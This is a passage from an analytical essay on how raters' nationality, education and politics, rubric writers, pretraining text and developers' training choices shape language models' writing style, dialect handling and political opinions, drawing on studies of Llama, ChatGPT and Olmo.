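In March 2024 Scale AI's work site Remotasks cut off access in Nigeria, and Chooi used this change to study two Meta models. Meta had released Llama 2 the previous summer, and it released Llama 3.1 four months after the closure. If Nigerians had helped train only the earlier model, its post-training should have pulled it towards Nigerian English. Meta has not disclosed where its raters lived, so Chooi had to infer from the company's probable use of Scale that some were Nigerian.

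Chooi measured how much each model's two-word sequences differed from those in samples of Nigerian and American English, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English, before and after post-training | Distance from American English, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.6913 → 0.6946 | 0.7062 → 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.6915 → 0.7091 | 0.7064 → 0.7224 |

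Post-training moved both models away from both kinds of English. Llama 2 moved 0.0033 less from the Nigerian sample than from the American one, while Llama 3.1 moved 0.0016 more from the Nigerian sample. These differences are tiny, and the two samples contain different kinds of writing, which could matter more than nationality. After post-training, Llama 2 avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English also tends to, and Llama 3.1 did not. This is the most suggestive evidence, but Meta changed much else between the two models. The use of "delve" fits the theory badly, since Llama 3.1 used it 12 times and Llama 2 seven times in samples of similar size, although both counts are too small to be conclusive.

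In an essay about being mistaken for a machine, the Kenyan writer Olang explains the resemblance differently, tracing a taste for balanced sentences and transitional phrases to a particular kind of schooling. If that is right, a model could pick up the style from raters in many countries who learned formal English at school, or from formal prose in its pretraining text, so looking for one nationality would miss the cause.

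#### Where the style enters

The stage at which a style appears helps narrow down its possible causes. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) applied a method for removing AI-sounding style to open models at successive stages of training. In one family, the method cut an AI detector's success on college essays by 51 percentage points when applied just after the model had learned from example answers, and the style was generally strongest at that stage. Whoever writes the examples, whether a person or another model, may therefore influence style more than whoever compares replies.

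A habit in commercial models' Mandarin writing suggests that companies' own choices matter too. *Not X, but When* (2026) found 0.94 uses of a "not X but Y" construction per 10,000 characters in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models. Ten of 12 open models stayed below 0.5, even though most had been through some of the same training stages. The open models were small, which may explain part of the gap. But ordinary post-training evidently does not have to produce the habit, so the cause must involve the commercial models' data, methods or size.

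### How models treat other Englishes

If African raters had passed their everyday English on to models, those models might be expected to handle such varieties well. Fleisig's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (2026), includes a study in which native speakers judged ChatGPT's replies to different varieties of English. According to Ugwuanyi, the study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties. Replies to non-standard varieties contained 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning content than replies to Standard American English, and ChatGPT failed to understand the user 9% more often.

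Ugwuanyi also cites a test by Lin and colleagues in which models from several developers reasoned less reliably on questions in African American Vernacular English than on the same questions in standard American English. In another trial, ChatGPT-4 was asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English and produced an exaggerated version full of Nigerian Pidgin, which an academic in Lagos would not use in an abstract. These are older models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

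None of this shows that raters from these communities were absent. Ugwuanyi argues that developers typically instruct raters to reward correctness and consistency, which in practice means standard English. A Nigerian rater who follows such instructions, and who passed a grammar test like Meta's to get the job, would mark down sentences she might say at home. The model could therefore learn to write for an American reader even if most of its raters were Nigerian.

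### Professional and national norms in rubrics

Rubrics can carry a country's rules more directly than preference comparisons can, because rubric writers put those rules in writing. Suppose a user asks whether her employer can dismiss her tomorrow without notice. An American lawyer's rubric might award 5 points for explaining that most American employees work "at will" and have no general right to notice, 4 for mentioning exceptions such as discrimination, and 3 for advising her to check her contract. If the user is in Britain, a correct reply would say that employees with more than a month's service are generally entitled to at least a week's notice. That reply would earn 7 of the 12 points, while one that gave her the American rule would earn all 12.

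The lawyer in this example is competent, so a stricter credential check would not help. Specifying the country in the question would fix the problem, as would having lawyers from several countries write criteria.

Evaluations give some indirect evidence of such a tilt. A developer that adjusts a model until it does well on GDPval, which OpenAI built around American occupations, rewards American professional practice. HealthBench's criteria may be less tied to one health system, because its physicians have practised in many countries. To measure the effect on a model, researchers could train two copies on the same legal questions, using rubrics written by lawyers from a different country for each copy, then see which country's law each copy assumes when a user doesn't name one.

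The best evidence on social class is still OpinionQA's pattern by income. OpinionQA compares one trait at a time, so its income and education patterns may largely describe the same people. It also groups people by their current income rather than by the families they grew up in.

### The same model trained on different groups

Experiments that hold the model fixed and change only whose judgments it learns from are much better evidence of cause. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. They then trained seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They also varied technical choices, such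 as the rating scale and how to handle disagreement among raters.

| Comparison | Difference in the trained models' replies |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White people's ratings instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
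| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity 0.203 lower |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity 0.139 lower |

The last row compares two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

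Raters' backgrounds made a small but consistent difference, and the technical choices made larger ones. Some of the technical effects are partly due to the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, so keeping only unanimous ratings would leave roughly 260 of the 1,761. Majority voting's weakness isn't only due to having less data, because averaging also leaves one rating per reply and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

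The results for emotional awareness need more caution. Conservative and Black participants rated replies higher on it than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. GPT-4o-mini scored the models. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may still reflect one group's idea of what emotional awareness sounds like. Ali and colleagues did not compare raters by education, the contrast most relevant to credential screening.

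In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), crowdworkers judged whether a content moderator should treat two sentences alike, and their answers varied with education, age, politics and LGBTQ+ identity. Models trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on the same test. These models only predicted fairness judgments, so they resemble a reward model more than a chatbot.

#### Varying the mix

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, asked what happens when two groups supply unequal shares of the data. They took OpinionQA questions on which most members of one group gave a different answer from most members of another. This left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They reworded questions from one part of each set 25 times, and made training sets in which the share of answers from the first group ranged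 from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets, using example answers alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. Their measure was

agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer.

The models exaggerated the imbalance between groups in the training examples when they answered questions covered in training. If 70% of the examples followed one group, the models would tend to side with that group on more than 70% of these questions. On questions not covered in training, the models still moved towards the larger group, but less, and the effect levelled off once that group supplied about 70% of the examples. Having the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, although their answers still followed the mix of examples.

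This held for education as well as for party and religion, so a pool with a modest majority of graduates could in principle produce a model that nearly always gives the answer graduates favor. But the experiment was far more concentrated than real training. Its training sets consisted entirely of questions that divide the groups, and it used majority answers from a survey instead of raters' judgments. By contrast, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified only about 2.5% of the documents in an open model's post-training data as politically left or right.

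Adding a more balanced group of raters later may not undo the effect. A second round of training on example answers did restore balance when the mix was roughly even. DPO on an even mix changed models little, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some models trained with GRPO could not return to balance with any mix.

Models can also pick up opinions from data that contains no explicit politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) trained models on material about economics or music that had a left-wing or right-wing slant, then tested them on OpinionQA. The model trained on left-slanted music data matched people on the left better than people on the right by 0.076, and its answers shifted on topics such as gun policy. Training on right-slanted economics data brought the gap close to zero. A rater who never sees a political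 question might still influence a model's politics, though ordinary rating work would presumably have a much weaker slant than material chosen for it.

### Rival explanations

Pretraining text is the strongest alternative to the rater pool as an explanation for models' political opinions, because base models show recognisable stances before raters are involved. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open model families and used other models to classify the documents. The pretraining text contained 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The researchers then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice sites and compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in their training data. The correlation was 0.88, and it was present in most of the base models.

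If that figure rests on eight points, one for each issue, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation could also arise if the data and the models both reflect which policies are popular. Even so, raters cannot have caused a stance that was present before they started work.

Ceron and colleagues could examine post-training data for only one model family, Olmo 3, where it leaned further left, by 4.5 to 6.3 times. Hired raters may have had little to do with that either. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3's developers used a GPT model to judge some of the preference pairs for the chat version and took the worked examples for the reasoning version from two other companies' models.

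AI feedback only partly replaces human raters, because the judging model has usually been trained on human ratings itself. Liu and colleagues used models with learned opinions to train smaller ones, and the smaller models picked up those opinions even when the training data contained no opinion questions. A developer that replaces its raters with another company's model may therefore inherit the preferences of that company's raters. Written principles add a different influence, since whoever drafts them decides what the judging model should reward.

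Instructions to human raters can also override personal taste. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter of two correct replies, a physician in Manila and one in Boston will mostly choose the same reply, whichever they personally like better. Meta's agreement test for Llama 2 raters probably had a similar effect. When a developer lets raters interpret the criteria themselves, as Anthropic did with "harmful", their backgrounds can influence the ratings more.

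Users may also influence a model after its release. Meta, for example, trains on users' conversations, and people who return to a flattering or familiar style could reinforce it even if no rater liked it. Users are self-selected too, so their feedback would replace one demographic skew with another.

Training on automatically checked tasks leaves the least room for raters' opinions, but it can still change a model's style. In the AI-style study, the removal method cut detection of news articles from one model family by 12 percentage points after preference training and by 28 points after the final stage, which used automatically checked rewards. This suggests that a recognisable style can grow stronger during training without new human judgments.

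### Raters' backgrounds and companies' choices

The main evidence that raters' backgrounds matter comes from controlled experiments. When Ali and colleagues changed only the group that supplied the ratings, seven models changed in consistent directions. Liu and colleagues found that training can enlarge an imbalance instead of averaging it out. Judging by the arithmetic for word choice, small preferences also add up over millions of judgments.

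Those who think companies' decisions matter more than the make-up of the rater pool can point to the same experiments, in which the training method and the treatment of disagreement usually made more difference than the rater group. They can also point to Grok, which alone lacked a clear left-wing lean. Leading developers buy from overlapping vendors, so a deliberate decision by Grok's developer seems a likelier explanation than a difference in raters. However, the developer also employs tutors who may differ from other companies' raters, so a difference in raters could still be part of the explanation.

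The second view has more support for political opinions, where pretraining sets a direction early and companies have strong reasons to intervene. Raters probably have more influence on matters that nobody at the company thought to specify, such as how long a doctor's answer should be or whether a worried parent hears the reassurance first. Guidelines usually don't cover some of these, and few people would think to test for them. Developers also decide how far to let raters differ, and a company that recruits widely but trains only on unanimous judgments will discard most of the variety among its raters.
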